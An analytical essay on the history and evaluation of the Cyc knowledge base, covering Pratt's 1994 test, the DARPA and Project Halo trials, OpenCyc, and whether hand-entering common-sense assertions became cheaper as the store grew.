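This also changed how the machine reasoned. Singh (2002), in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*, describes a program that works directly on English sentences, using rules that turn one pattern of words into another. When someone types "My cat is sick" into a search engine, it reasons roughly as follows:

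1. People care about their pets, and I am a person, so I care about my pets and want them to be healthy.
2. A cat is a kind of pet, so my pet is sick.
3. A veterinarian helps sick pets, and therefore makes sick pets healthy.
4. So I want to call a veterinarian, and the program searches for that.

The answer is sensible, but the reasoning is loose. The program stores the fact that veterinarians help sick *animals*. The published chain changes "animals" to "pets", although the program has no stored fact that pets are animals. The rule in step 2 replaces a word with a more general one, so it could also turn "cats purr" into "pets purr".

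Singh accepted that his program would make errors. He wanted researchers to give up on perfectly reliable inference and look for several independent arguments for the same conclusion, as a table with many weak legs can carry a heavy load. This works only if the arguments don't all fail together, as they will if they rely on the same bad rule. Such errors hardly matter in web searches, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but they would matter a great deal in the long chains of deduction that had impressed Bradbury in Lenat's talk.

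By early 2002 about 8,000 people had contributed some 400,000 items, far more cheaply than Cycorp could have produced them. About a third did not fit any of the 90 or so sentence patterns Singh had identified. Growth then slowed, and the next 200,000 items took nearly three years. By late 2004 the site had about 600,000 items from more than 14,000 people, according to KDnuggets' *The Open Mind Common Sense Project* (2005). Singh's plan needed millions of volunteers, far more than had contributed. Even at the original pace of roughly 300,000 items a year, collecting 300 million would have taken a thousand years.

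Singh died in 2006, and Havasi and others continued the work. The English collection passed a million sentences and became part of ConceptNet, a network of concepts joined by labelled links. But Havasi says the team no longer actively collects sentences from volunteers. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) had already proposed extracting such sentences automatically from ordinary text.

People like Voss hoped to skip hand entry by building a "baby machine" that learned like a child. Singh objected that nobody had written a learning program that could keep going without getting stuck, and that AM and Eurisko had both got stuck. He also cited McCarthy's principle that a program can learn only what it is capable of being told.

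Singh did disagree with Lenat about architecture. He thought a machine would need new ways of coordinating many kinds of thinking, whereas Lenat and Feigenbaum had denied that intelligence needed any undiscovered control mechanism. Singh used an example of Minsky's, in which a woman runs across a road in front of a car, then remembers her injured knee and wonders what her friends would have thought if she had been killed. Minsky found 19 kinds of mental activity in this, from reacting to a sound to moral reflection.

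### Hillis and contradictions

In an interview recorded in October 2016 and released in July 2017, Danny Hillis, who founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, blamed Lenat's insistence on logical consistency. Hillis recalled hiring Lenat for a project to put the Encyclopaedia Britannica into a computer and search it for contradictions. He said Lenat soon left and took the project with him to start Cyc. The 1985 plan to encode an encyclopedia fits this story, but Hillis was speaking more than thirty years later, and Lenat traced Cyc to what he had learned from Eurisko.

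Hillis thought knowledge was too complicated to make consistent, and that every addition to Cyc risked breaking something. When he returned to the idea himself, he recorded who had made each statement and when. His store would record that a certain person had said Taiwan is a province of China, rather than recording the claim as fact, and could also record that somebody else had denied it. Many people could then add information without checking it against everyone else's.

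He was a little unfair to Cyc, whose staff could have put the rival claims about Taiwan in separate microtheories. But they still had to decide which microtheory a statement belonged in and whether it was consistent with the other statements there, which Hillis's contributors didn't have to do.

His method postpones that work. Suppose one person says that all ferries carry lifeboats, and another says that a certain boat is a ferry. A program can conclude that the boat carries lifeboats only if it accepts both people's claims, and a proof with twenty steps may depend on twenty such decisions. The method therefore suits looking up facts better than long chains of reasoning.

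Hillis's company Metaweb used it for Freebase, a public database of facts about subjects such as people, places and films. Google bought Metaweb in 2010, used Freebase in the fact boxes beside its search results, and later closed the public version. Freebase was probably the most widely used thing any of these builders made, but it didn't include the kind of facts that people leave out of what they publish.

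### Where the explanations conflict

All four agreed that deduction from logical statements written by one company's staff was not enough, but none concluded that people can't design a mind. Their explanations otherwise lead to quite different predictions.

If Cycorp had obtained another 300 million good assertions, Singh would have expected them to solve a large part of the problem. Voss would have expected almost no gain in intelligence, because Cyc still couldn't learn. Goertzel would have seen them as more knowledge for a mind that somebody still had to build, and Hillis would have doubted that they could fit together at all. Voss and Singh also differed over grounding. Voss thought a system without senses could not have meaningful concepts. Open Mind's sentences were no more connected to the things they described than Cyc's assertions were, but Singh did not treat that as a reason to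 stop collecting them.

Cyc's results had little influence on most of these views. Goertzel had been publishing his theory of mind since 1993, and Hillis said he had always known that Lenat's idea was wrong. Singh relied most on Cyc's record, because he compared the size of its knowledge base with the size of the job.

The builders' own projects couldn't show which explanation was right either, because Webmind ran out of money and Open Mind ran short of volunteers. Tests of Cyc itself could have distinguished between some of the explanations. Adding the relevant assertions should have corrected most of Cyc's wrong answers if it mainly lacked facts, but Cyc should have kept failing if its logic was at fault.

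## What the tests of Cyc showed

Both sides had very few outside tests of Cyc to argue from. Around 2000 they mostly cited a Stanford computer scientist's short visit in 1994, which went badly for Cyc, and a Pentagon trial in 1998, which went well.

### Pratt's visit

Vaughan Pratt visited Cyc in 1994, about ten years after Lenat's staff began writing assertions. He spent two and a half hours with the system, supervised by a Cyc engineer. Hiltzik misdated the visit to 1984, the year the project began, which makes the results look much more excusable than they were.

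Pratt brought a long list of questions. Shawn Stoffer, a student at the University of New Mexico, gave some examples in *CYC: Building HAL* (2000). One was to work out the height difference between Tom and Harry, given the differences between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry. Another was whether a person could be taller than himself. Pratt asked hardly any of the questions, because it soon became obvious that they were too hard for Cyc.

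Cyc did well at selected tasks, such as finding contradictions between two databases. But when Pratt asked whether people can run, or how big the Earth is, the program got bogged down searching its knowledge base.

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer on the Extropians list, had read Pratt's report. Finney summarised the gaps in June 2001:

| Cyc contained | Cyc did not contain |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
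| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Pratt gave another example in Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002). Cyc had the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities, he said, but not that you die without food. The gap between hunger and starvation probably explains this:

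```
lack of food  →  hunger        (in the store)
hunger        →  starvation    (missing)
starvation    →  death         (in the store)
```

Without the middle line, the engine could not get from lack of food to death. One more assertion would have fixed it.

Similarly, Cyc could not conclude that bread isn't a drink just because nobody had said it was one, since its knowledge base also lacked many true statements. Somebody had to add that food and drink normally don't overlap.

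Lenat could fairly say that his staff were there to fill gaps like these. But the failure on "Can people run?" may have been of a different kind. Pratt told Hiltzik that Cyc had "no mechanism for finding specific facts", which suggests that the engine sometimes failed to find facts in the store. That would have been a worse problem for Lenat, because adding facts makes a search harder, as Dreyfus had warned. Cycorp's programmers later told Pratt that they had fixed the fault. Even if they had, the fix could not have supplied the missing link between hunger and starvation.

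By 2002 Pratt thought the project's premise was wrong. He wanted researchers to improve how computers reason with facts instead of giving them more facts. Lenat attributed this view to physics envy, the same charge Yudkowsky was making against the field that year. Lenat told Stanford Magazine that until somebody found the "Maxwell's equation of human thought", his approach was the only way to get common sense into a computer.

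Pratt's examples support Lenat better than they support Pratt. Most of them are cases where Cyc lacked a fact, and a program that reasoned better would still have lacked it. They do count against Lenat's schedule, because a year before Cyc was due to switch from hand entry to reading, it could not connect hunger with starvation.

The visit was a weak test in other ways. Pratt was one person with a few hours, and we can't estimate from his examples what share of everyday questions Cyc could answer. He conceded at the end of his report that his expectations had been too high. Stoffer reasonably asked what that implied about MCC, which was about to spin Cyc off as a commercial product.

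### The Pentagon trial

Hiltzik reported a much better result. He wrote that in July 1998 the Pentagon gave the teams behind Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of difficult material to program in, then asked a series of strategic questions. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored better than all the other systems combined.

This trial was part of High-Performance Knowledge Bases, a three-year, $34 million program run by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The organisers said the main evaluation took place in June 1998, and their published results show a much smaller victory.

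The part that suited Cyc best was about managing an international crisis. Two teams, led by the companies Teknowledge and SAIC, each built a system to answer an analyst's questions. Teknowledge built its system on Cyc. SAIC combined theorem provers, which derive conclusions from logical statements, with text-search programs and several smaller knowledge bases from universities and research institutes. SAIC also used the top level of Cyc's hierarchy of concepts.

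The scenario was a fictional conflict between Saudi Arabia and Iran that ended with the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping. This sounds a lot like the question about a Middle Eastern war and oil blockades that had impressed Bradbury in Lenat's talk. If it was the same exercise, the story that the question had stumped an agency's experts is puzzling, because the organisers had written an answer key.

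One question was what risks Iran would face if it closed the strait. The key listed five acceptable answers, including economic sanctions and a limited military response, each with an explanation and sources. The organisers then turned their sample questions into templates. In this question, they could replace "risks" with "rewards", Iran with another country, and closing the strait with taking hostages or sponsoring a terrorist group. The templates allowed billions of questions, so a team could not prepare an answer to each.

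Each system answered seven batches of about 110 questions:

1. The sample questions, which the teams had had for months.
2. New questions made from the templates.
3. The same questions four days later, after the teams had improved their systems.
4. Fresh questions close to those in the second batch, to check that the improvements carried over.
5. Questions about a changed scenario.
6. The same questions after another four days of improvements.
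7. A last set of fresh questions.

Experts marked each answer from 0 to 3 for correctness, and gave separate marks for the explanation, the sources and how the system had represented the question.

Teknowledge's system won, answering more questions than SAIC's in every batch and getting more of them right. The gap was smaller among only the questions each system answered. On the sample questions, Teknowledge got full marks for correctness on nearly 80 percent of its answers and SAIC on nearly 70 percent. The two were about level on the next three batches, at roughly 60, 70 and 60 percent. Teknowledge then led by about ten points on the last three.

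Teknowledge's lead was larger when the standard was good marks on all four criteria at once. Its system met that standard about twice as often as SAIC's, although neither did so very often. It also translated all the questions from English automatically, with some small corrections by the team in later batches, while SAIC's system translated very few.

Cyc did less well in another part of the trial, where systems had to work out how an enemy would get round obstacles. For example, they had to predict how the enemy's engineers would get vehicles across a river after a bombing raid destroyed the bridge, and how long it would take. Four groups entered. The organisers rated the systems from the University of Southern California and George Mason University best, and judged that both worked at an expert's level. Teknowledge's entry and a planner from Edinburgh, both of which ran in Cyc, came behind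 them. Edinburgh's answers were mostly correct, but it attempted few problems. George Mason's program had learned many of its rules from an expert's worked examples.

The company's claim is therefore misleading at best. Only one other system competed on the crisis questions, and two systems without Cyc did better on the bridge problems. The claim may have had some basis, since SAIC had put its system together from the work of several research groups. Hiltzik also wrote that the result led the Pentagon to make Cyc the core of a new program on large knowledge bases. The trial was already part of such a program, so he may have meant the one that followed it.

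Even the smaller victory is evidence for Lenat's argument that a broad store of knowledge keeps a program from being helpless outside a narrow specialty, because Cyc's clearest advantage was in how many questions it could attempt. But the organisers compared the two systems to students with very different preparation. Teknowledge's team had a mature knowledge base and a working translator, while SAIC's was still connecting its components. Nobody ran Teknowledge's system without Cyc's general knowledge, which would have shown directly how much that knowledge helped.

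The trial also covered a carefully limited subject. *HPKB lessons learned*, a later message from people planning another evaluation, says the final version of the experiment had a specification of nearly 100 pages. The program's main measures were correct answers within that subject and how fast the teams could add knowledge. Both depend on the people entering the knowledge as well as on the software.

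### Finney and Hanson

The Extropians were arguing about Hiltzik's article on 21 June 2001, the day it came out. Finney began by saying that Pratt's review had made him sceptical of Cyc and that he was afraid OpenCyc would disappoint. Chatbots of the time understood nothing and got by on tricks like changing the subject and flirting. He thought it would be ironic if one written in 50 kilobytes of Basic impressed people more than a program that tried to do the job properly.

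Hanson pointed out that the same article described the Pentagon trial right after its account of Pratt's visit. If the organisers had acted in good faith, he wrote, the trial was strong evidence that Cyc was much better than its competitors. He thought Cyc was probably a long way from having most of common sense, but probably much further along than anyone else. He suggested that if Pratt wanted more objective measures of progress, he should create some himself.

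Finney missed the Pentagon result when he first read the paper, but he later thought it fitted Pratt's finding that Cyc's answers seemed to depend on whether someone had entered the particular fact. Cyc was very good at combining facts that people had entered, and the trial seemed to consist of entering 300 pages and asking about them. Finney didn't consider this a test of common sense. Cyc had been used this way for nearly 20 years, and he added that its trainers' experience over that time mattered just as much.

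Hanson doubted that the two were so separate. He replied that common sense might be what you need to set up the concepts for a new subject, in which case a team with Cyc would do better at absorbing 300 unfamiliar pages.

The organisers had published their results more than two years earlier, but neither man cited them. The results support Finney on the main point, because the questions came from known templates and the teams could keep adding knowledge. They also show that Hanson was too generous in calling Cyc much better than the competition, but they give some support to his idea about new subjects. After the sample questions, Teknowledge and SAIC were about level on the answers they gave until the organisers changed the scenario, and then Teknowledge pulled ahead. This may be because general knowledge helps people adapt a system to new material, although Teknowledge's team may simply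 have been quicker at adding facts.

They also disagreed about how much Cyc could have improved since 1994. Finney estimated that the store held about half a million rules when Pratt visited, shortly after the staff had removed redundant entries and cut it to a quarter of its size. This is close to Whitten's count for 1995. By 2001 the store was about three times bigger. Finney doubted that this made a qualitative difference, because Pratt had expected far more than three times what he found. Hanson agreed that Cyc must still be far below Pratt's hopes, but thought it might be a remarkable achievement anyway. Whether it was good enough to be useful depended on the intended use.

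Finney also complained that Cycorp seemed not to have invited Pratt or any other outsider back to see how much the system had improved. He had looked on the web for a later independent analysis and found none. This lack of outside access is also the best answer to Hanson's challenge to Pratt, who had written a list of questions but had no way to keep putting them to Cyc. Fifteen years later, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis was still describing the problem. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) explained that newcomers found the system hard to use and even harder to inspect, so any proper evaluation would need the company's help.

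Hanson also wrote that if Cyc eventually succeeded, other AI researchers should have to explain why they hadn't been helping. Finney thought this was unfair, because researchers have to try many paths when nobody knows which will work. Hanson felt that this let everyone off too easily, and suggested idea futures, his proposal for markets in which people bet on scientific questions. But a bet on Cyc would have needed an agreed test of success, which they didn't have.

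### OpenCyc

Finney feared that OpenCyc would disappoint people, but he still thought the public release would be a big step forward, since it would at least let outsiders try Cyc. Cycorp planned to release OpenCyc in late summer 2001 but did not do so until 2002. Stanford Magazine gave its planned size as about 60,000 assertions and 5,000 concepts; the full Cyc knowledge base then had about 1.5 million assertions.

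OpenCyc contained only 4 percent of Cyc's knowledge base, so tests of it could not show much about the rest. If it could not answer a question about hunger, the missing assertion might have been in the part Cycorp did not release. People could still try to build things with it. In *Contextual Vocabulary Acquisition using OpenCyc* (December 2002), Anuroopa Shenoy, a student at the University at Buffalo, described a project to connect OpenCyc to another reasoning program. Shenoy wanted to give that program the background knowledge it needed to work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text. Lenat had hoped Cyc would eventually do something similar for itself.

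Later releases were much larger. According to Davis, the version of June 2012 had 239,000 concepts and just over 2 million facts, more than the whole of Cyc had contained in 2001. But most of these facts were taxonomic, meaning they sorted things into categories. A taxonomy can record that bread is a kind of food, but not the rule that people who go without food for long enough will starve.

Finney's fear of disappointment was largely justified. Davis wrote in 2016 that AI researchers looking for knowledge about the world turned to "anything but CYC", including Wikipedia, ConceptNet and WordNet, a database of relations between English words. He found this extraordinary, as if mathematicians had good algebra software but were trying to extract their formulas from Wikipedia articles instead.

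Davis thought researchers might be foolishly ignoring something valuable in Cyc. Its customers had kept paying for 30 years, so they were presumably reasonably satisfied. But few outsiders knew how those customers used Cyc, so the payments were hard to interpret.

### Project Halo

Project Halo was Cyc's most carefully designed test. Paul Allen, who had invested in Cyc, also owned a company called Vulcan, which wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences. For a pilot study, Vulcan hired three teams, from the research institute SRI International, the German company Ontoprise and Cycorp, and gave each the same 70 pages of an introductory college chemistry textbook.

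The teams had four months to turn the pages into formal knowledge, guided by 50 sample questions. Vulcan then locked the systems on identical servers and released an exam of 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement tests that American high-school students take for college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their own formal languages, and a committee checked that nobody had added extra help to the translations. Three chemistry professors graded each answer on its correctness and the quality of its explanation.

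One question asked what sodium azide, the chemical in car air bags, turns into when it decomposes. Another asked why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water doesn't. All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most graders gave each system more than 40 percent for correctness, which is roughly a 3 on the exam's five-point scale. The average human score was 2.82.

SRI came first, Ontoprise was slightly behind, and Cycorp came third. The order varied by section:

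- On the 50 multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise got about 70 percent and Cycorp a little over 50.
- On the longer questions, which mostly involved calculation, Cycorp had a slight lead.
- On the free-form questions, SRI was clearly ahead.

Cycorp's multiple-choice score was low partly because of how its system chose answers. If the system could not prove any of the five options right, it tried to rule out the wrong ones. Sometimes several options remained, and it submitted them all and got no marks. The other teams had specified in advance whether their systems should prove an answer or eliminate the wrong ones.

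The free-form result is more damaging. Vulcan had included questions in that section that went a little beyond the textbook and needed some common sense, partly to see whether SRI's and Cycorp's existing general knowledge would help. Cycorp had brought 6,000 concepts from OpenCyc and another 8,000 from the full store, and had added about 1,000 new ones. Its knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the organisers found no measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. Ontoprise had started from nothing and used 41 concepts and 345 rules.

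Cycorp's defenders could reasonably reply that chemistry was a poor subject for showing common sense. Vulcan had chosen it partly because it was fairly self-contained and needed little reasoning about uncertainty or diagrams. They could also reasonably point out that SRI had professional chemists helping to write its knowledge, while Cycorp relied on its own staff. But the test was still relevant, because Lenat had originally wanted Cyc to be a foundation for expert systems, and Cycorp's system was an expert system built on Cyc.

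Cycorp's system was also the slowest. It took more than 12 hours to run the exam and crashed the server, while Ontoprise's took two hours and SRI's five. After all three teams made repairs, Ontoprise's time fell to nine minutes and SRI's to half an hour, but Cycorp's system needed about 27 hours. The organisers thought its larger store of knowledge explained some of the difference.

Cycorp also got the lowest marks for explanations. Its system could produce English for every step of a proof, and some answers ran to more than 16 pages. The graders rarely found mistakes in these explanations, but complained that the chemistry was buried under trivial steps. Lenat had set out to record what a writer assumes every reader already knows. Cyc had a great deal of this knowledge, but could not determine which parts to leave out of an explanation. The problem was at least partly fixable, since Cycorp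 reported substantial progress on filtering explanations in later projects.

All three systems failed badly on several questions that required them to examine their own methods. One question asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid, and whether the result was believable. The usual shortcut multiplies a constant for the acid by its concentration and takes the square root to get the amount of hydrogen ions:

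```
√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸
pH = −log(3.6 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 7.4
```

A pH above 7 can't be right for an acid, because it means that the solution is alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies, which hardly matter in stronger solutions but are most of the total here. If you include them, the pH comes out just below 7. A good student would notice that the answer made no sense and look for the reason. All three systems also failed a question about the difference between a 3 written in front of the formula for nitric acid and the small 3 inside it. They had the relevant facts but no method for comparing them. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have called these methods more knowledge to type in, but in this exam even a system with a hundred times as much stored knowledge as the others lacked them.

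Vulcan estimated that each team had spent around $10,000 per page, or about $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that price, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million to encode. Cycorp's costs were of the same order as Ontoprise's, although Cycorp started with nearly two decades of stored knowledge.

### Finding out why an answer fails

Halo's organisers went through every lost mark and tried to classify what had gone wrong. This kind of analysis could have helped people decide between the explanations for Cyc's difficulties, but theirs covered only 70 pages of chemistry. Davis proposed doing something similar for common sense.

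He pointed out that checking whether Cyc's assertions were true would teach researchers very little. People had written them by hand, so nearly all of them presumably were. The difficult thing to measure was how much was missing, because nobody has a list of everything that common sense includes. He suggested taking samples of everyday inferences from several sources, such as the ones a reader makes to follow a short story, and asking of each one:

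- Does Cyc contain the knowledge that the inference needs?
- If it does, can the engine draw the conclusion? If it can't, are its methods too weak, does it take too long, or does it prefer some wrong answer?
- If the knowledge is missing, how much work would it take to add it without spoiling other answers?

Pratt's examples show why these questions matter. The link between hunger and starvation was missing, and anyone could have added it in a minute. But if the store already held the fact that people can run and the engine couldn't find it, adding more facts would not have helped. Davis thought that four or five outside experts could do the work with help from someone at Cycorp, if each gave several months over a couple of years.

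Cycorp later published a set of common-sense questions generated from Cyc, for testing other AI systems. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, noted that the questions offered a rare view of what was inside Cyc. In one group of 247 questions, the program being tested had to decide whether something would probably be damaged when it hit concrete. Davis thought the set mostly showed that Cyc had a huge taxonomy of things with properties and "a random collection of inference techniques".

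## Whether writing knowledge by hand gets cheaper as the store grows

Davis asked how much work it would take to add a missing piece of knowledge to Cyc. Lenat's plan depended on that work shrinking over time. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues named manpower as one of the two main limits on building large software, and they designed Cyc to ease that limit. Copying and editing old entries was supposed to reduce the work of writing new ones, and Cyc's ability to read would then reduce it further.

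Suppose the store holds n assertions and the next useful one takes c(n) hours of someone's time to write. Lenat needed c(n) to fall steeply as n grew. People who say that hand engineering doesn't scale think c(n) stays about level, or even rises because each new assertion has to fit with more of the old ones. The plan would have failed even if c(n) had stayed level. If Cyc needed a hundred times as much knowledge as it had in 1995, it would have needed a hundred times as much labour, which nobody was going to pay for.

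### Assertions per person-year

The obvious check is to divide the published totals by the labour that went into them:

| Date | Assertions | Person-years | Average per person-year | Average since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 | |
| 2001 | 1.4 million | 500 | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| 2020s | 30 million | 2,000 | 15,000 | about 19,000 |

Taken at face value, the figures imply that the labor needed per assertion rose tenfold in the late 1990s and then fell by a factor of about nineteen. The increase is probably not real. To get from 100 person-years in November 1995 to 500 by June 2001, Cycorp would have needed an average of about 70 people, and it had only 65 in 2001. Lenat's figure of 100 person-years probably left out people whom the later estimate included.

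If instead only the 20 or so philosophers wrote assertions after 1995, their work comes to about 112 person-years. The rate then fell from 10,000 assertions per person-year to about 3,600 if the store started that period with Lenat's million, but rose from 4,000 to about 8,900 if it started with the 400,000 "significant" assertions in Whitten's guide. The figures for the first seventeen years therefore don't show whether adding an assertion took more or less labor as the store grew.

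The later figures are also rough. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes Cyc as a 50-person project lasting four decades. That makes 2,000 person-years, so the total appears to be the headcount, including programmers, multiplied by years. The 30 million figure is Tsai's estimate, though Lenat and Marcus also speak of tens of millions.

Matthews (2004), in *KRAKEN*, a Cycorp report on a military project, put the store at 2.2 million assertions. That is 800,000 more than in 2001, or around 4,000 a year for each of 65 staff. If the later figure of 30 million is right, nearly all of the speed-up came after 2004. By then, Cycorp had begun to use games and language software to collect knowledge, although Lenat and Marcus write that people still checked every assertion.

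None of these rates comes close to what Lenat had forecast. Copeland reports his estimate that two more person-centuries would take the store from 1 million assertions to 100 million:

```
99,000,000 / 200 = 495,000 per person-year
```

That is about fifty times the 1995 rate, or one assertion every 15 seconds of the working day. Nobody can write logic that fast, so Lenat must have assumed that the program would do nearly all the work while people supervised. At the long-run average of 15,000 assertions per person a year, the same 99 million would take 6,600 person-years.

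The average cost of an assertion did fall, from about $36 by 2001 to under $7 by the end, according to the published totals. Heiko Paulheim's 2018 estimate, cited in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), is $5.71. He put the cost of a statement at 1.85 cents in DBpedia and 0.83 cents in YAGO, two knowledge bases that programs extracted from Wikipedia. Those statements aren't equivalent to Cyc's, because Wikipedia mostly states things that readers don't already know, while Cyc was meant to hold common sense. Still, even after the fivefold fall, an assertion in Cyc cost hundreds of times more than an extracted statement.

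Formal knowledge has become cheaper still. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) reports that the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ontologies (formal descriptions of kinds of thing and how they relate) for a protein database at less than a dollar each. This resembles the collapse in cost that Lenat expected, but it didn't come from a hand-written store reaching critical mass.

### Why counts mislead

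Counting assertions can make useful pruning look like a loss. If Finney was right that the pruning before Pratt's visit cut the store to half a million rules, a quarter of its earlier size, Cyc's staff must have removed about 1.5 million. At 10,000 rules per person per year, that is 150 person-years of output, more labour than Lenat said had gone into the whole project. The store presumably lost very little knowledge, because the entries were redundant.

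A general rule can also replace a great many specific ones, as with Cyc's entries for occupations. Lenat and Marcus, for example, ask how Cyc can infer that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. Someone could enter the fact that nothing is both a moose and a mouse, but Cyc would need a similar fact for every other pair of kinds. They estimate that the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would require (10⁴)², or about 10⁸, such facts. (Counting each pair only once halves this.) Cycorp's staff instead had Cyc use the standard biological classification and added one rule: if neither of two groups falls under the other, assume that they have no members in common.

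That rule added one to the count. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the aim was to build Cyc as quickly as possible, not to maximize or minimize the number of axioms. A low rate may therefore mean the staff were writing more general rules, and the high rate after 2004 may mean they were adding easier facts.

### What a larger store does for its writers

Lenat and Marcus describe how staff found knowledge to write down. They took a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked how a reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. The reader knows because horses have heads and barns don't. The writer would then generalise this to animals and add that a thing with a head normally has only one, that two horses don't share a head, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life. Very little of this has to be written again to handle a similar sentence about a cow.

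The store also helped directly with writing new assertions. If someone entered "different horses don't share a leg", a tool moved up Cyc's hierarchy from horse to physical object and from leg to physical part, and suggested the broader rule that different objects don't share parts. Another tool showed the writer any existing assertion that seemed to contradict the new one, so the writer could put the two in separate contexts.

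These are reasons for the work to get easier, but both tools also show why it might not. The broad rule about parts is false of two houses that share a wall, and someone has to handle that exception. In a Nautilus article quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, David Auerbach wrote that specifying rules along with their exceptions created a "snowballing programming burden". His example is that cats have four legs, except for the ones that don't. He overstates the burden, because a default rule doesn't have to list every injured cat. But somebody still has to find and enter each exception that matters to an answer, and a larger store has more rules that the exception could affect.

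Hiring more people didn't solve this. Output per person falls in many large projects, but Lenat and Marcus report that Cycorp's total output generally fell when it tried larger teams, because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer. If only about fifty people can work on the store at once, each writing 15,000 assertions a year, they would add 750,000 a year. Going from 30 million to 100 million would then take 93 years, even at a fairly low cost per assertion.

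### How much a new job can reuse

The share of a new job that existing knowledge covers is a better measure than the count. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues studied this in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (1999), during the first year of the Pentagon program that included the 1998 trial. If a job needs n terms or assertions and its builders can take k of them from an existing knowledge base, the extent of reuse is k/n. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others.

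In *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000) applied the measure to two years of work at SRI, which was part of the team that lost to Teknowledge. SRI started with roughly 3,000 general terms, drawn largely from Cyc. These terms and the statements connecting them supplied 16 percent of SRI's final knowledge base, but only 8 percent of what the system used to answer questions. SRI's own knowledge base, as it stood just before testing, supplied 62 percent of the final knowledge base and 71 percent of what the system used.

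The benefit varied widely by subject. For time, the Cyc-derived terms covered everything SRI needed, so k/n was 1. They also covered paths, such as a pipeline from one place to another. For space, they included "borders with" but not "eastern". For a question about whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the Shah fell, the engineers had to add ballistic missiles as a kind of weapon, but could reuse the general terms for who performed an action, what tool they used, and whether one time was later than another.

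A simple calculation shows what such figures are worth. If every item takes equally long to write and reuse costs nothing, a team finishes a job faster by a factor of:

```
1 / (1 − k/n)

k/n = 0.16  →  1.2 times as fast
k/n = 0.62  →  2.6 times as fast
k/n = 0.98  →  50 times as fast
```

Lenat's forecast was about assertions rather than jobs, but a fiftyfold saving from reuse alone would require a store that already held 98 percent of whatever knowledge was needed next. Reuse also takes work. Chaudhri and colleagues had to translate the Cyc-derived material, understand it and remove the parts they didn't want. Two groups on the same team had represented one party's support for another's action in different ways, and they met to resolve the difference. The engineers also tended to prefer their own representations to other people's.

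This was a weak test of Cyc, because the shared material was mostly vocabulary and contained none of the if-then rules that were supposed to hold Cyc's common sense. But in Project Halo, Cycorp's own team had far more of the store and got no measurable benefit from it. SRI's figures also show the pattern a skeptic would expect. After someone writes about a subject, the next entry on that subject takes much less work, but the savings are much smaller when the subject changes, and common sense covers nearly every subject.

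### Letting experts do the typing

Cycorp also tried to change who wrote the knowledge. DARPA funded a program to let people with no training in AI build knowledge bases. *Rapid Knowledge Formation*, from the University of Texas at Austin, dates the program to 1999–2003. Texas researchers on an SRI team built a system in which an expert draws a map of linked concepts, using parts from a library of general events and things. Cycorp's system, KRAKEN, instead collected knowledge through a sort of conversation with the user.

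Matthews gives a made-up example in which the user asks whether Americans eat dogs. KRAKEN first checks whether the user means the animal or the hot dog, then whether the question is about all Americans or some of them. It could also use Cyc's existing knowledge to ask about a new concept. One tool started with question forms that staff had written by hand, and by the end of the project it was asking questions that Cyc had generated. This change is probably the clearest sign that Cyc's existing knowledge was reducing the work of adding more.

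Cycorp tested KRAKEN on molecular biology, then rules for criticising military plans, and then judging terrain. In the final year, up to four military experts, each in a different city, added to and corrected one another's entries. Matthews reports that most of what they entered could go straight into the store by then. But Cycorp's specialists still had to repair some of it by hand, including entries that confused a kind of thing with a single example of it and queries that didn't work as written.

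With KRAKEN, the experts could take over much of the work of knowledge engineers, who had solid training in logic. They could not replace the ontologists, the scarcest writers, who decide the basic categories, and the program never aimed to replace them. The program accounted for about 133,000 of Cyc's 2.2 million assertions, or 6 percent.

Reading was always supposed to save the most labor, but the report is more discouraging about it. In 2004 Cyc handled simple sentences fairly well but could not link a pronoun to something in an earlier sentence. If one sentence said that Mary saw the dog in the window and the next said that she wanted it, Cyc could not have worked out what she wanted.

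### The cost of having more to search

Each assertion added to the store can slow later proofs, because the inference engine may have to check it. Suppose ten rules could apply at each step of a proof and the answer is five steps away. The engine may have to try 10⁵ chains of rules, or 100,000. If the store grows until twenty rules could apply at each step, this becomes 20⁵, or 3.2 million, which is 32 times as many.

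A bigger store is not always harder to search. When the engine answers a question about rivers, it can skip the rules about weddings because they don't lead to conclusions about rivers, and microtheories let it ignore whole bundles of assertions. Rules that apply to almost anything, such as the one about objects not sharing parts, do make searching harder. Cycorp encouraged its staff to write such general rules because they kept the store small.

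Cycorp's main answer was to separate what Cyc knows from how it reasons. Cyc stores every assertion in CycL, but it can also keep copies in forms that suit its special-purpose modules. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general search would climb from the city to the state to the country, and so on. A special-purpose module instead looks in a table where Cyc has already worked out every such pair. This is quick but takes up more space, since a chain of 10 places has only 9 links but the table must hold 45 pairs.

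Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc answers a question by running the fastest module that can make progress, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc could often produce arguments of a hundred steps in seconds.

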